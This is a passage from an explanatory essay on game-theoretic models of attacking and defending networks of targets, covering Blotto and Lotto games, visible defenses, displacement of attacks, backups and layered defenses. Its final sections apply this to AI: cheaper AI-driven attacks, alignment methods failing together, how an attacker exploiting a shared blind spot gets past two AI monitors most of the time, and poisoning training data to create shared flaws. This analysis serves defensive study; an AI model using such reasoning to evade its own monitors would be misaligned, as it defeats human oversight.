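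The amount the defender needs depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker must meet its budget only on average. A strike of 20 units is twenty times the attacker's average spending. If the attacker could never spend more than 1 unit at a time, the defender could put 1 unit on each target, 100 in total, and never lose, because the model awards ties to the defender. The claim that the Lotto game closely approximates the Blotto game applies to counting and does not carry over here.

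A defender with a small budget gains much less from a strict limit. With 10 units, it can put a full unit on at most ten of the 100 targets, so an attacker who puts 1 unit on a random target gets in at least 90% of the time. The budget needed to hold every target also grows in proportion to the number of targets. The gap between counting the targets held and having to hold them all therefore remains under either kind of budget, but the figure of 1,000 applies only to attackers who can save up. That describes a group that stockpiles unknown software flaws for one large operation fairly well, but not a gang with a fixed number of burglars.

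### Why attackers strike one target or all of them

In another family of models, neither side has a fixed budget. Each buys as much force as it likes at a price of 1 per unit, and the value of winning limits its spending. The defender gains v_D by holding every target, and the attacker gains v_A from one breach. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) concludes that the attacker in this situation hits every target, while *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) concludes that it hits at most one.

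They disagree because they make different assumptions about luck. Clark and Konrad treat each target as a lottery in which a side's chance of winning is its share of the spending there (a contest success function with an exponent of 1), so even a small attack has some chance. Kovenock and Roberson assume the higher spender at a target always wins.

Suppose a defender puts 16 units on each of four targets, and an attacker has 12.8 units to spend. Under the lottery rule, one concentrated attack succeeds with probability 12.8/28.8, or 44%. If the attacker instead puts 3.2 units on each target, each attack succeeds one time in six, and the chance that at least one works is 52%. Spreading is better because the first units spent on a target raise the chance of success more than later ones do, and because the attacker gets a separate chance to succeed at each target.

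Now suppose the higher spender wins, and the defender puts the same random amount, between 0 and 40 units, on each of the four targets. A single attack of 12.8 units succeeds 32% of the time. An attack of 3.2 units succeeds only 8% of the time, and attacking all four targets with that amount doesn't help, because the attacks all succeed or fail together. Even if the defender drew a separate amount for each target, the chance that at least one of the four small attacks succeeded would be only 28%, so the attacker does better to concentrate on one target.

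Which assumption fits depends on the attack. Phishing emails to every employee resemble the noisy case, because each takes little effort to send and some recipient may be careless. An attempt to overwhelm a server with traffic is closer to the decisive case, since the attack fails if the server has enough capacity. Kovenock and Roberson defend the extreme version as a benchmark for intermediate cases too. In a contest over a single target, any exponent above 2 gives both sides the same expected payoffs as a contest with no luck. That result covers one target at a time, so it is only suggestive for a network of targets.

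The two models differ much less on when the defender surrenders. Under the lottery rule, the defender always protects its targets if v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A. If the higher spender wins, the condition is that v_D is at least nv_A. A defender with ten times as much at stake as the attacker therefore sometimes surrenders when it has more than eleven targets in the first model, or more than ten in the second. With 100 targets, it surrenders about 90% of the time in both, and its expected gain after costs is zero.

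A case with four targets, a v_D of 200 and a v_A of 80 shows why. If the higher spender wins, the defender should either spend nothing or put between 0 and 50 units on every target. The second option costs 100 on average and succeeds half the time, which is worth 100, so the defender breaks even. But if the defender always spent nothing, the attacker would send only a token force, and a modest defense would become profitable. In equilibrium the defender spends nothing 37.5% of the time. Clark and Konrad find that with enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each one.

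Surrender is a sensible response to a loss the defender can survive, such as theft from a chain of shops. A country facing an engineered disease has far more at stake, so in these models it would keep defending even if it had many more targets to cover. But the models also assume that the defender can buy as much protection as is worth the price. A country may run out of money, staff or time long before it has that much protection, and then the models with fixed budgets are a better guide.

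Kovenock and Roberson also predict that an attacker facing a highly motivated defender will often do nothing. If v_D is greater than nv_A, the attacker doesn't attack with probability 1 − nv_A/v_D. A quiet period may therefore mean that defenses are deterring attacks, so it doesn't show that the attacker can no longer strike.

### A laboratory test

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both models on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each game had four targets. A defender earned 200 points for holding all four, and an attacker earned either 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Players could spend up to the value of their own prize, and they lost whatever they spent. Half the sessions used the lottery rule, and in the other half the higher spender on each target won it.

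Every student played 20 rounds with each attacker prize, switching between attack and defense halfway through, and met a randomly chosen opponent in each round. The predictions in this table follow from the two models' equilibrium formulas:

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker struck at most one target | Defender covered all four | Attacker won, predicted | Attacker won, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
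| Lottery, 40 | 54% | 92% | 52% | 51% |
| Lottery, 80 | 51% | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| Higher spender wins, 40 | 89% | 87% | 40% | 33% |
| Higher spender wins, 80 | 81% | 62% | 69% | 68% |

When the higher spender won each box, the students behaved much as the theory predicts. Attackers concentrated on one box or stayed away. With the larger attacker prize, defenders covered every box 62% of the time, against a predicted 62.5%, and covered none 30% of the time, against a predicted 37.5%.

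In theory, attackers under the lottery rule should have struck all four boxes every time, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger one. More than half the time they struck one box or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need, which here was one.

It is less clear how much this habit reduced their earnings. After excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, Kovenock and colleagues matched the remaining strategies against those of randomly chosen defenders. With the smaller prize, attacks on one box earned 3.8 points on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. With everyone included, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1, and with the larger prize attacks on one box earned very slightly more. Many of the heaviest spenders had attacked all four boxes, so their overspending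 hid some of the advantage of doing so.

Both sides also overspent, by 21–47% under the lottery rule and roughly 10–22% under the other rule. Overspending is common in contest experiments, and here it meant that attackers and defenders both earned less than the theory predicts.

The comparison between the two prizes is relevant to cheaper attacks because, in the theory, doubling the attacker's prize has the same effect as halving the cost of each unit of attack. Under the rule that the higher spender wins, doubling the prize raised the attackers' success rate from 33% to 68%, and the defenders' average spending on each box fell from 24.4 points to 15.8. So cheaper attacks may do harm partly by discouraging defense. Under the lottery rule, the attackers' success rate also rose, but the defenders spent about the same as before.

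The experiment supports the theory's account of how people concentrate or spread their efforts in a simple game. Real attackers may differ from students in either direction. A professional might learn to spread attacks when luck matters, and an AI system that can compute the best response has less need for a rule of thumb. Defenders who expect a single attack because people tend to attack that way could then be unprepared.

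### The assumptions that matter most

The one-breach formula assumes that all targets are equally exposed and that any breach is a total loss. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) relaxes these assumptions by placing the targets on a network, where the defender wants to keep as many links working as possible. A link works only if the defender holds the targets at both ends, so the attacker can break it by taking either one.

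They solve this game for networks whose targets fall into two groups, with links only between the groups, such as a star, a line, or a ring with an even number of targets. The defender keeps X/(4Y) of the links if X is less than 2Y, and 1 − Y/X otherwise. This matches the one-breach formula with n equal to 2, however large the network, because each link depends on only two targets. With X at 10 and Y at 1, the defender keeps 90% of the links in a network of 100 targets but has only a 5% chance of holding all 100 targets.

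The shape of the network still affects where the resources should go. In a star, every link runs through the center, so the defender puts more there. Aghajan and colleagues show that in any other kind of network, the defender can guarantee itself at least as large a share of the links as in a star. Their results suggest that more connected networks are easier to defend, but attacks in their model do not spread from one target to the next, so this does not apply to a computer worm.

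Kovenock and Roberson's model includes redundant networks, in which the attacker has to defeat every copy. In a separate paper, they let the two sides value each target differently and find that the game can then have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the budgets and values no longer determine how well the defender will do.

A second assumption is that all defensive resources are interchangeable. A filter that blocks malicious emails does nothing against a stolen laptop, while a skilled security engineer can help with both. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) gives the defender several kinds of resource and specifies how effective each one is against each kind of attack, but one successful attack of any kind still compromises the system.

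The quantity α is the sum, over all kinds of attack, of the attacker's budget divided by the total effective defense against that kind. The defender can guarantee a success rate of at least 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and at least 1/(2α) if α is greater than 1. The defender's task is to divide its flexible resources to minimize α.

Suppose an attacker spends 3 units on phishing and 1 on malware. The defender has 4 units of email filtering, which works only against phishing, and 8 units of staff time. If the staff deal only with malware, the sum of the attacker-to-defender ratios, α, is 3/4 + 1/8, or 0.875, and the defender succeeds 56% of the time. If the staff can also work on phishing, where they are 80% as effective, the defender does best by moving about 45% of staff time to phishing, which raises the chance of success to 67%. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn find that this flexibility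 helps most when specialized resources are scarce.

The guarantee is provably the best possible for two kinds of attack, with one specialized and one flexible resource. For five kinds, the computed upper and lower limits on the defender's success in a randomly generated example differed by less than 0.00000003 at every budget tested. There is still no general proof. The model gives the attacker a separate budget for each kind of attack, so the attacker can't move money from phishing to malware when phishing stops working. A strategically capable attacker probably could, so the model may overstate the benefit of flexible defense.

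The third assumption is that both sides know the budgets. If the defender is well funded, with X at least nY, its best strategy is to put the same random amount, between 0 and 2X/n, on every target. This range doesn't depend on Y, so the defender can act without knowing which attacker it faces, although it needs to know that to judge how safe it is. With 1,000 units and 100 targets, it holds every target 95% of the time against an attacker with a budget of 1, and 50% of the time against one with a budget of 10. A poorer defender has to match its range to the attacker's budget, so a wrong estimate can also lead it to choose the wrong strategy.

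Paarporn and Marden list several papers in which the players lack information about each other or about the targets, but classify them as games in which each side counts its wins. Less is therefore known about how hidden budgets change the one-breach game. *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2012) relaxes the original game's assumption that unspent resources are worthless. This matters for a hospital, which can treat patients with any money it doesn't spend on security.

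In these models, both sides move at the same time. Kovenock and Roberson defend this assumption for cases where the attacker must commit before it knows where the defenses are, or where the defender can hide or move them quickly. Random patrols fit that description, but walls and published security standards do not. If the defender with 1,000 units put 10 on each of its 100 targets, fixed and visible, an attacker with an average budget of 1 could save up, strike one time in ten with slightly more than 10 units, and succeed on every strike. The chance of a breach would double from 5% to 10%.

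## Attackers who observe the defense and choose where to strike

When a defense is visible, the attacker can study it before deciding where to strike. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding.

Attackers don't always benefit from seeing the defense before they strike, even though they no longer have to guess. Moving first also makes the defender's problem much simpler. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender who moves first can do best without randomizing, by dividing its resources so that the attacker's best option is as poor as possible.

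### The equalizing rule

Suppose a government has $125,000 to protect a port, a power station and a reservoir. A successful attack would cost the government $12 million at the port, $6 million at the power station or $2 million at the reservoir, and the attacker would gain the same amount. An attack on an unprotected site always succeeds, and each $1,000 spent on a site lowers the chance of success there by one percentage point. The attacker sees the spending and strikes the one site with the highest expected gain.

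If the government spends nothing, the attacker chooses the port. Spending elsewhere does no good while the port remains the best target, so the first $50,000 should go there. This halves the attack's chance of success and reduces the expected loss to $6 million, the same as at the power station. After that, the government has to reduce the expected loss at both sites together, because the attacker will choose whichever is higher. Each further $1 million reduction at both sites costs $8,333 at the port and $16,667 at the power station, so the remaining $75,000 reduces the expected loss at each to $3 million. The reservoir gets nothing because an attack there, though certain to succeed, would cause a loss of only $2 million.

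The attacker's expected gain at each site depends on how the government divides the $125,000:

| Division of the money | Port | Power station | Reservoir | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | $7 million | $3.5 million | $1.2 million | $7 million |
| In proportion to value | $3 million | $3.75 million | $1.75 million | $3.75 million |
| Equalizing rule | $3 million | $3 million | $2 million | $3 million |

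Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, derive a formula for this common level. If the defender can afford to protect m targets completely and spreads that protection over the k most valuable ones, the level is

q = (k − m) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₖ)

where vᵢ is the attacker's gain from target i when nobody protects it. Here m is 1.25 and k is 2, which gives $3 million. The right k is the one for which q falls between the value of the last protected target and that of the first unprotected one.

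Further safety costs more each time another target joins the group. In the example, cutting the attacker's best option by $1 million costs $8,333 while only the port matters, $25,000 once the power station also matters, and $75,000 once the level drops below $2 million and the reservoir needs protection too. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also considers spending on border controls, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once. A border measure that stopped one attacker in three would lower the expected loss from $3 million to $2 million, the same reduction that $25,000 would buy at the sites. If the government had twenty ports like this one, that reduction would cost about $167,000 at the sites, while the border measure might cost no more than before.

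Under the strict weakest-link rule, a breach anywhere is a total loss, so every target has the same value. Under the equalizing rule, the defender then strengthens the easiest target until it is as hard to breach as the next easiest, and no target is too minor to protect.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

The values in the rule are the attacker's, and the defender may have to guess them. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models an attacker who knows its own preferences and a defender who has only probabilities for them. The levels then no longer have to match exactly, and the defender should spend until another dollar would do equal good at every funded site, counting the attacks it would divert to other sites.

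Because of those diversions, a site can be too secure. Bier (2005), in an earlier report also called *Choosing What to Protect*, mentions that famous landmarks may attract terrorists out of proportion to the damage an attack would do. Suppose an attacker values destroying a monument at 10 and a crowded station at 4, while the defender would lose $1 million at the monument and $20 million at the station. If attacks succeed 10% of the time at the monument and 30% at the station, the attacker's expected value is 1.0 at the monument and 1.2 at the station. The attacker chooses the station, and the defender expects to lose $6 million. If the defender reduces protection at the monument so that attacks there succeed 15% of the time, the attacker's expected value there rises to 1.5. The attacker then chooses the monument, and the defender's expected loss falls to $150,000. Discarding resources can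 therefore help a defender who has no way to improve the station, although it never helps in the counting version of the Lotto game.

Bier finds that with enough similar targets, protecting any of them costs more than it saves. If a defender can't tell which of N targets an attacker prefers, each has a 1/N chance of being attacked, while the cost of protecting it stays the same. Bier concludes that a defender should concentrate on a few especially attractive targets or make attacking more costly in general, and that trying to guard every bridge or inspect every shipping container will probably be futile. This reasoning holds for a single attack with a bounded loss. If the loss is large enough, protecting even thousands of targets can be worthwhile, although for any fixed loss there is still some number of targets beyond which it isn't.

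Deterrence can help because an attacker may have better options than attacking. In the port example, if an attack costs the attacker more than $3 million, counting risk and missed opportunities, the government's $125,000 deters the attacker altogether.

### Secrecy, patrols and signals

Bier finds that defenders who have spent their money well should usually make their defenses public. Doing so can leave them no worse off, because they could always publish the plan they would otherwise have kept secret, and visible defenses may steer attackers toward targets where an attack does less harm. Defenders who have spent badly have more reason to keep their defenses secret.

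This result assumes that the defender can divide protection finely and that the first dollar does the most good. A single guard can't be divided, even one who always stops an attack when present. If the guard stands at the port every night, the attacker goes to the power station and gains $6 million. If the government instead picks the guard's location at random each night, with a two-thirds chance of the port and a one-third chance of the power station, the attacker expects to gain $4 million at either site. The government can publish those odds as long as it conceals where the guard will be each night.

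The same reasoning explains why the chance of a breach doubled in the one-breach Lotto game when the defender committed to defenses the attacker could see. The higher spender always wins in that game, so protection goes from useless to complete at a single level of spending, and the defender benefits from keeping that level unpredictable.

Large random schedules are hard to compute. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) addresses the scheduling of US air marshals, who could cover only a fraction of some 29,000 flights a day. Even 100 flights and 10 marshals allow about 17 trillion assignments. The paper's method avoids listing them by tracking only the probability that each flight has a marshal, since an attacker on one flight is unaffected by marshals on the others. An earlier system of this kind was already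 scheduling checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport.

Secrecy and deception also help when the attacker doesn't know where the valuable things are. Heavy security around a building may reveal that it holds something valuable. Computer defenders exploit this uncertainty with *honeypots*, which are worthless machines made to look valuable.

The problem is harder when the defender knows about a weakness that the attacker doesn't. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, points out that visibly protecting a weak site can reveal that it is weak. Suppose two data centers look identical and a breach of either would cost $10 million. One has a hidden flaw, so attacks on it succeed 80% of the time, against 20% at the other. An attacker who can't tell them apart picks at random, and the company expects to lose $5 million.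 If the company visibly reinforces the flawed center and cuts an attack's chance of success there to 60%, the attacker infers that this center is the weaker one and strikes it, and the expected loss rises to $6 million. But if the same work cuts the chance to 10%, the attacker strikes the sound center instead, and the expected loss falls to $2 million.

Powell's general result follows this pattern. When weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, secrecy usually matters more than fixing the weak sites, and the defender should allocate its money the same way whatever it knows about the sites' weaknesses. When weak sites are easier to improve, fixing them may be worth revealing that they are weak. Software updates raise the same problem, since the Russian-speaking hackers described earlier found flaws by studying the repairs.

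### Where blocked attacks go

Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that over the next three years, aircraft hijackings fell steeply and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and attributed both changes, as well as a rise in assassinations, to the detectors. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama account of Enders's research, describes the substitution as one for one, so the detectors did not change the total number of incidents.

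CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, gives pooled figures from a 2006 review of five studies by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The reviewers found no significant effect when they combined the two.

Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are closer to several analyses of one episode than to five separate tests. The combined effect was not statistically significant, but there could still have been a modest benefit or harm. The evidence that attackers switched methods is stronger than the evidence that they switched exactly one for one.

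Counting incidents can miss a change in how much harm they do. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so metal detectors may have moved attackers toward a more harmful kind of attack. Hijackers also found ways around the detectors, first with plastic guns and later with bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassy grounds fell but attacks on diplomats elsewhere rose.

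Displacement can also help the defender. If protection moves attackers from a nuclear plant to an empty warehouse, it has worked even though the number of attacks is the same. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign of a successful defense.

### When separate defenders spend too much

The earlier public-goods models mostly predict that defenders spend too little, because each one's protection also benefits others. Displacement leads them to spend too much instead, because protection that diverts the attacker to another defender benefits one at the other's expense.

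Suppose a burglar will try to rob one of two identical shops, and a successful burglary costs the victim $100,000. An alarm costs $20,000 and cuts the burglar's chance of success from 100% to 90%. If neither shop has one, each expects to lose $50,000. If only one shop buys an alarm, the burglar goes to the other, so the buyer pays $20,000 and loses nothing more. If both buy one, each pays $20,000 and still expects to lose $45,000 to burglary. Each owner is better off with an alarm whatever the other does, so both buy one, and together they are $30,000 worse off than if neither had.

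In Bier's model, total waste can grow without limit as the number of separate defenders increases. An insurer that covers both shops would have no reason to pay for defenses that only move a burglar from one to the other, and Bier argues that insurance could therefore reduce overspending.

According to Kovenock and Roberson, Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) find overinvestment even in a network where an attack can spread between members, as a computer virus does. This is more surprising than the shop example because each member's security also protects its neighbors, which should encourage free-riding. But the attacker in their model observes everyone's security before choosing where to begin, and the incentive to be a less attractive starting point can outweigh the incentive to free-ride.

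Bandyopadhyay and Sandler observe that when one terrorist group threatens several countries, any country that weakens the group also protects the others, so each is tempted to leave that work to someone else. Governments may therefore spend too much on pushing attacks onto their neighbors and too little on reducing the number of attackers.

### Waiting for the first breach

A defender who can't tell which weakness an attacker will use can also wait for attacks to reveal it. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore (2009) model this in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. In each round the attacker exploits the easiest weakness still open, if doing so is profitable. The defender knows only roughly which weaknesses are easiest to exploit, but learns from each attack and can repair what it exposed before the next round.

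Suppose a company has ten possible weaknesses, each of which costs $100,000 to repair, and attackers will find only two of them worth exploiting. If the company knew which two, it could repair them for $200,000. Since it doesn't know, it can either repair all ten for $1 million or wait for both attacks and then repair the weaknesses they exposed. If each breach costs $250,000, waiting costs $700,000, which is cheaper than repairing everything. If attackers could profit from six of the weaknesses, waiting would cost $2.1 million, and the company should repair everything at the start.

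Spending little on security can therefore be rational even when good defenses are available. Böhme and Moore also find that waiting to add protection is less attractive when adding it later costs much more than building it in.

The strategy works only if the defender survives the first breach. In the example with two profitable weaknesses, waiting stops being worthwhile once a breach costs more than $400,000, and a company destroyed by a breach can't use what it learned. The defender also has to notice the attack, work out how it happened and finish the repair before the attacker returns. An attacker who can stay hidden for months defeats the strategy even without doing much damage at first.

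### What AI changes in these models

AI affects at least four quantities in these models. One is the attacker's effective budget, since halving the cost of each attempt has the same effect as doubling the budget. In the one-breach Lotto game, either change doubles the chance that an attacker breaches a well-funded defender.

The number of attackers also matters. If skill is scarce, few groups can mount serious attacks, and a target can be safe because they all prefer another one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker whose main constraint is human labor, which AI agents can replace. As more people become able to attack, displacement offers less protection, because the targets one attacker passes over may be attacked by another.

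AI can also make reconnaissance take less effort. With software that easily examines every gate, the blind raider in the rotten-gate example becomes the informed one. The models in this section assume that the attacker sees the defenses, so they become more accurate for attackers who previously had to guess.

The fourth quantity is the number of targets worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers have concentrated on widely used software and valuable victims because studying a system and building a working attack takes expensive labor, even if few victims use that system. Suppose a specialist charges $20,000 to attack a small company and has a 20% chance of stealing $50,000. The expected return is $10,000, which is less than the fee, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can make an attempt for $500, even a 5% chance of success gives an expected return of $2,500.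 An attacker who tried this on 10,000 such companies would expect a profit of $20 million.

Attackers don't need very capable agents to make small targets profitable. In February 2026, the best results Zhuo and colleagues listed for four tests of generating attacks ranged from 0.2% to 54.5%. Models have improved since, but a low success rate could already be enough if attempts were cheap and failures had few consequences.

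Automated attacks undermine one reason for leaving small targets undefended. Bier compares a capital city's water system with the many small systems that serve towns, and argues that each small one is fairly safe because there are so many of them. That holds if an attacker can strike only once, but an attacker who can automate the attack might strike hundreds, and then their number no longer protects them. Zhuo and colleagues add that a neglected system can also give an attacker access to a more important one connected to it.

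In the port example, deterrence costs less when attacks are more expensive to mount. If an attack costs $3 million, nobody attacks the reservoir even when it is undefended, and spending $125,000 on the other two sites is enough to make attacks on them unprofitable. If an attack costs $1.5 million, the government has to spend $187,500 to protect all three sites.

Attackers are also limited because every attack can expose the method behind it. If each use of a method has a 1% chance of leading defenders to discover it and repair the flaw everywhere, the method will last for about 100 attacks on average. Attacking thousands of small targets may therefore use up a method that would have been worth more against one large target. But this limit depends on how well defenders share what they learn and act on it, and a small town's water company may be slow to do either.

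Copies of one AI model may also behave alike. If 1,000 attempts each have an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly work. If the copies all reason the same way and fall for the same decoy, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that any succeeds could be as low as 0.5%. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between, since the copies meet different systems and their outputs are partly random. An attacker can also use several models or give the copies different instructions. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to change their methods when they run into a defense.

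## Redundancy, layers and containment

A defender can also redesign a system so that one breach no longer decides the outcome. A hospital with a single copy of its patient records loses them if an attacker destroys that copy. If it keeps five copies at separate sites, the attacker has to destroy all five. Because one surviving copy is enough, the hospital's protection follows the best-shot rule instead of the weakest-link rule.

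### Backups reverse the odds

The one-breach formula that Paarporn and Marden give for the Lotto game still applies, but with the roles swapped, because the attacker is now the side that has to win everywhere. If the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y and there are k backups, the attacker's chance of success is:

- Y/(2kX) if Y is less than kX
- 1 − kX/(2Y) if Y is at least kX

If the hospital and the attacker have equal budgets, the hospital keeps its records with probability 0.9 when it has five copies, compared with 0.5 when it has one. The hospital spends its whole budget protecting one copy, which it picks at random and keeps secret. The attacker doesn't know which copy is protected, so it has to spend the same amount on all five. It can afford to do this only one time in five, and those attacks succeed half the time.

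Backups help protect records from destruction, but each extra copy gives a thief another target, and a thief who wants to read the records needs only one. With equal budgets, the hospital would have a 90% chance of saving at least one of its five copies from destruction, but only a 10% chance of keeping a thief out of all five.

Most systems have backups for some parts and not for others. Kovenock and Roberson measure the exposure of such a system by adding 1 for each target whose loss alone would be fatal and 1/m for each group of m targets that back each other up. In their model, where each side buys as much force as it likes, exposure replaces the number of targets in calculating the chance of a breach. One example has six targets without backups and two groups of five that back each other up, so its 16 targets have an exposure of 6.4. If the defender values success 32 times as much as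 the attacker does, the chance of a breach is 10%, compared with 25% if none of the 16 targets had backups.

Doubling both groups to ten backups would lower the exposure only from 6.4 to 6.2. Giving one of the exposed targets a single backup would lower it to 5.9. If backups cost about the same everywhere, a defender should start with the targets that have none.

In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) apply the same measure to networks in which every point must be able to reach every other. Suppose messages pass through either of two relays, then a single exchange, then any of three more relays. An attacker can cut the network by taking both first relays, the exchange, or all three later relays. The exposure is 1/2 + 1 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and the exchange accounts for more than half.

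### When a protected hub is the best design

*Network Design and Defence* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2012) models a defender who both designs and protects a network, paying for each link and each protected site. An attacker then sees the network and its protections and removes up to k unprotected sites. The defender succeeds if all the remaining sites can still reach one another.

The cheapest way to keep the surviving sites connected is either a star with a protected center or an unprotected network with many spare links. If there are ten sites and the attacker can remove two, a star needs nine links and one protected site. An unprotected network needs at least three links per site, or 15 in total, so the star is cheaper if protecting its center costs less than six links. If the attacker can remove four sites, the unprotected network needs 25 links, and the star is cheaper if protecting its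 center costs less than 16 links. The defender builds nothing if both designs cost more than the network is worth.

A star network with an unprotected center is a very bad choice, because one strike on the center disconnects every site. With 1,000 sites, a random failure hits the center only one time in 1,000, so the network could run reliably for years and then collapse at the first deliberate attack.

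The result also depends on perfect protection. If an attack on a protected site still succeeds 10% of the time, the star fails 10% of the time. Two protected hubs, each linked to all the other sites, would reduce this to 1% if they failed independently.

In this model, an attack removes only the sites it hits. If an attack can spread along links, extra links become dangerous, and a defender without protection may do better to split the network into separate pieces. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) considers networks in which some members are secretly hostile. The best design for these networks is either a set of unconnected pieces of equal size or a star built around a protected core of several hubs.

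A secure network may also be much less useful. In *Secure and efficient networks*, Stupak (2023) values each site by its number of links. The defender secretly protects one site, and the attacker strikes one. With ten sites, a star is worth 18 before the cost of links and loses about 1 to the attacker on average. A network that links every pair of sites is worth 90 and loses about 8. The star is better only if a link costs more than about 90% of the value it adds. Stupak finds that the best design often lies between the two, with a fully linked core and few links at the edges. But the basic version of this model limits the loss to the site attacked, so it is of limited use for networks in which one site gives access to the rest.

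Someone also has to pay to protect the hub. In *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, Lillethun and Sharma (2024) find that a star network helps the defender by reducing the number of ways in, but that this advantage fades as the hub's owner gives less weight to losses elsewhere. They mention the 2021 hack of Microsoft Exchange Server, an email system on which many other networks depended.

### Attacks that need several steps

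To steal a company's payroll data, an attacker may have to get an employee to open a malicious file, then steal a password, reach the payroll server and copy the data without setting off an alarm. The defenses against each step form a layer. The attacker has to get through every layer on a route but needs only one route to succeed.

If there are n routes with k layers each, and each layer independently fails with probability q, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − q^k)^n. With 1,000 routes and layers that each fail 10% of the time, the results are:

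| Layers on each route | Chance that a given route is open | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Mediocre layers can therefore protect a large attack surface, as long as every route has them. They also make high reliability much cheaper. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% takes a sixth layer, which adds 20% to spending if all layers cost the same. In the one-breach Lotto game, the same reduction would take ten times the budget. A single layer can sometimes cover many routes, as an alarm on the payroll server does.

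The formula assumes the attacker gets one attempt on each route. If the attacker can try again, the value of the layers depends on what happens after a failure. If an attacker who fails at any of six layers has to start again from outside, getting through will take an average of more than a million attempts at individual layers. If the attacker can instead keep trying from the layer it has reached, it will take about 60. Layers therefore work much better when defenders notice failed attempts and throw the intruder out.

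### When layers fail together

The results in the table depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose each route also has a 0.001 chance of a flaw that defeats all its layers at once, such as every layer accepting the same stolen administrator password. With six layers, the chance of a breach then rises from 0.1% to 63%, and it would still be 63% with sixty layers.

This calculation assumes that such flaws occur independently on different routes. If a flaw on one route is always present on the others, the chance of any breach with six layers is only about 0.2%, but a breach could open all 1,000 routes at once. Using the same product everywhere can therefore make breaches rarer but much more damaging.

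*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Adding a method that fails half the time, independently of the others, therefore halves the remaining risk, while adding a more reliable one that fails in exactly the same cases as an existing method doesn't reduce the risk at all. Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them and tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the methods would fail together in practice.

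*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that two checks both fail when they may share a weakness. That chance is the product of their average failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail in the same situations.

Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. But suppose each misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 91% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the total. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but 8.3% of attacks get past both, even if their failures are independent within each kind. An attacker who discovers the unusual kind will use only that kind, and will get past both monitors 83% of the time.

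Strategic attackers have good reason to look for flaws that several layers share. An attacker facing six unrelated layers may need six techniques, and any five are useless without the sixth. If all six layers share a flaw, one technique can defeat them all, and it may also work against other organizations that use the same software. Ghanem adds that attackers can create shared flaws by planting bad examples in data used to train several AI models.

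Separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and these failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI. According to Ghanem, the 48 versions, from 23 models, also shared many failures, although taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 problems. Ghanem reports that majority votes among five versions in that study brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have.

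Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies forecasting together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Errors between copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies would reach 1.5.

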